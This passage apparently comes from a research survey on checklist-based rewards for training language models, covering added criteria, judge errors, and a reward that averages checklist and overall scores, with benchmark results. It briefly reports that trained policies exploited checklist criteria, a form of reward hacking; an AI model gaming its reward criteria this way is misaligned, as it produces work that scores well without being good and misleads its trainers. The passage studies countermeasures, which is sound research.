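Some developers add criteria against known tricks instead of searching for gaps prompt by prompt. When policies exploited certain criteria in their instruction-following checklists, He and colleagues took this approach. Their full method, which also trained its own checklist writer and judge, improved Llama 4 Maverick's score on their AdvancedIF benchmark by 6.7 points, but that gain doesn't isolate the effect of the added criteria. Such criteria also need a judge that can apply them, and Li and colleagues got better results after removing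 penalties that their judge often misapplied. ProRubric's failure clauses serve a similar purpose to the added criteria by voiding a whole group of criteria when a listed fault appears.

An overall score can penalise faults that no criterion mentions. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have a judge grade each response twice, once against the checklist and once as a whole on a scale from 0 to 10. If the prompt has no requirements that a script can check, the reward is

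$$r=\frac{s_{\text{list}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{overall}}}{1+\alpha}$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the overall score. With $\alpha=1$, a response that meets every criterion but gets an overall score of 0.2 earns 0.6. A response with a checklist score of 0.7 and an overall score of 0.9 earns 0.8. The formula is still a weighted average, so a high checklist score can partly make up for a bad response.

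Adding the overall score to the checklist helped much more with ranking responses than with training. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward scores the better response higher, the checklist alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7. When Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the checklist alone raised its average on three benchmarks from 40.3 to 47.2. Adding the overall score raised the average only to 47.8, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

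One possible reason is that they reduced $\alpha$ during training, so the overall score had the least influence near the end, when over-optimisation usually appears. They did not test other schedules. Two of the three benchmarks also measured compliance with explicit instructions, so faults outside the checklist were unlikely to affect the results. Adding scripts that check requirements such as length and required words helped more, raising the average to 49.9.
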